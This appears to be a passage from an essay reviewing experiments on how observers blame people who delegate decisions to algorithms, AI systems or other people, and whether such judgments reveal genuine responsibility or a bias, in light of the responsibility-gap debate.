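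After a bad result, observers treated people who had relied on an algorithm significantly better than those who had relied on a person. The choice made no difference when the result was good. The people delegating do not seem to have expected this, because they were not noticeably more willing to delegate to the algorithm.

The die protected the principal less than a person did, whereas here the algorithm protected the principal more. The human executors in the two experiments did different things wrong. The executor in Bartling and Fischbacher's game chose to be greedy, so receivers had somebody else to be angry with. An executor who gets puzzles wrong has only made mistakes, so there is less reason to let off the person who chose him. This explains why a human executor gave less protection here, but not why the algorithm gave more. Feier and colleagues had suggested beforehand that people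 might think a machine's failure was further outside the principal's control. If so, the participants were mistaken, since the algorithm was exactly as reliable as the human executors.

According to Carro and Lagnado, *Guilty Artificial Minds* (Stuart and Kneer, 2021) found that people blamed a robot less than a human or a corporation for the same decision about farming. People in the bank experiments likewise blamed an AI less than a human who made the same choice. They blamed the AI more than Brown when he only asked for money, but this doesn't conflict with the other findings, because it compares the AI with the person who made the request. The same data can therefore be used to support the claim that people go easy on machines or the claim that they are hard on them.

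This probably also explains some of the disagreement among newer studies. Carro and Lagnado cite 2025 work by Mei and colleagues, who found that people blamed the human less than the system in cases involving automated vehicles, and by Brailsford and colleagues, who found something similar for everyday tasks that people share with AI. Qiao and colleagues, also in 2025, found that people blamed humans and AI about equally in mental health care. The setting may also matter, since people expect different things of a car and a therapist.

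Blame also seems to depend on how much of a mind people see in the machine. Joo reported in 2024 that people who credited an AI with more of a mind blamed it more and held the human less accountable. In *Playing the Blame Game with Robots* (2021), Kneer and Stuart used a story about an AI system that risked poisoning people with a new fertiliser. They hypothesised that people blame such systems because they think a machine can have a guilty state of mind. If that is right, it supports Timaite and Castelle's suspicion that companies gain from calling their models "agentic". In *Guilty Artificial Minds*, Stuart and Kneer worry that blame might shift in this way from owners, users and designers to the machine.

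### Evidence about blame, or a bias to exploit?

Carro and Lagnado think their results run counter to the responsibility gap, because participants still held people responsible even when the AI had chosen the means. But Matthias and Sparrow argued that nobody would deserve the blame, which could be true even if observers blamed someone, since crowds have often blamed people who did nothing wrong. The experiments therefore bear on the gap only if ordinary judgments are evidence of what people deserve.

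There is a good argument that observers' reactions are evidence about who deserves blame. Philosophers test theories of blame against cases, such as the babysitter who forgets an allergy, and they doubt a theory that gives the wrong verdict on enough of them. John Rawls thought that we should adjust our principles and our judgments about cases until they fit together. If one philosopher's reaction to a case counts, the reactions of several hundred other people should count too, especially as most of them have no theory to defend. Their reactions are also not arbitrary. The 43 people who compared the drug companies excused only the company whose knowledge and control were in doubt, and philosophers set the same two conditions for blame.

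The best argument on the other side is that many of these judgments are inconsistent. Selling the rights to a drug cannot be both better and worse than raising its price, depending on whether we read about the two together or separately. Brown's fault cannot shrink because somebody describes his software as two programs instead of one. His case suggests that people treat blame as a fixed amount to be divided, even when they rate everyone separately. Paharia and colleagues suspect that the same habit explains people's leniency towards companies that act through others, and they call that leniency a bias.

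Principals can take advantage of observers' leniency toward people who delegate. In Bartling and Fischbacher's game, players who delegated earned about a quarter more than those who chose the unfair split themselves. To reduce blame, a company could route an unpopular decision through a contractor or describe its software as a team of agents. Newspaper readers usually hear about one case at a time, which is when people are most lenient.

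But comparing cases side by side does not always improve a judgment. As Paharia and colleagues admit, it can make people give too much weight to whatever is easiest to compare, such as the price of a pill. A sensible test is whether people still hold a judgment, and can give a reason for it, once they know the relevant facts and have seen the comparison. Leniency towards the company that fixed the price through a contractor fails this test. The belief that Brown is less to blame for asking for money than for ordering a robbery would probably pass, because he may not have wanted or expected a crime. People also blame him less when the machine has two parts. That judgment would probably fail, but nobody seems to have asked people to rate both versions together.

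The high ratings for the AI should be interpreted more cautiously. If machines lack the capacities that blame requires, a score of 74 does not make them blameworthy. Some participants may also have used "blame" to mean little more than "cause", as people do when they blame the weather. In the same version of the story, the AI's average rating for causing the losses was 80. *Allocating moral responsibility to multiple agents* (2020) distinguishes two reasons why people might blame whoever carries out a decision: the executor causes the harm directly, and he knows what he is trying to achieve. Researchers could ask participants whether they think the machine knows what it is trying to achieve, and whether it would be fair to resent it.
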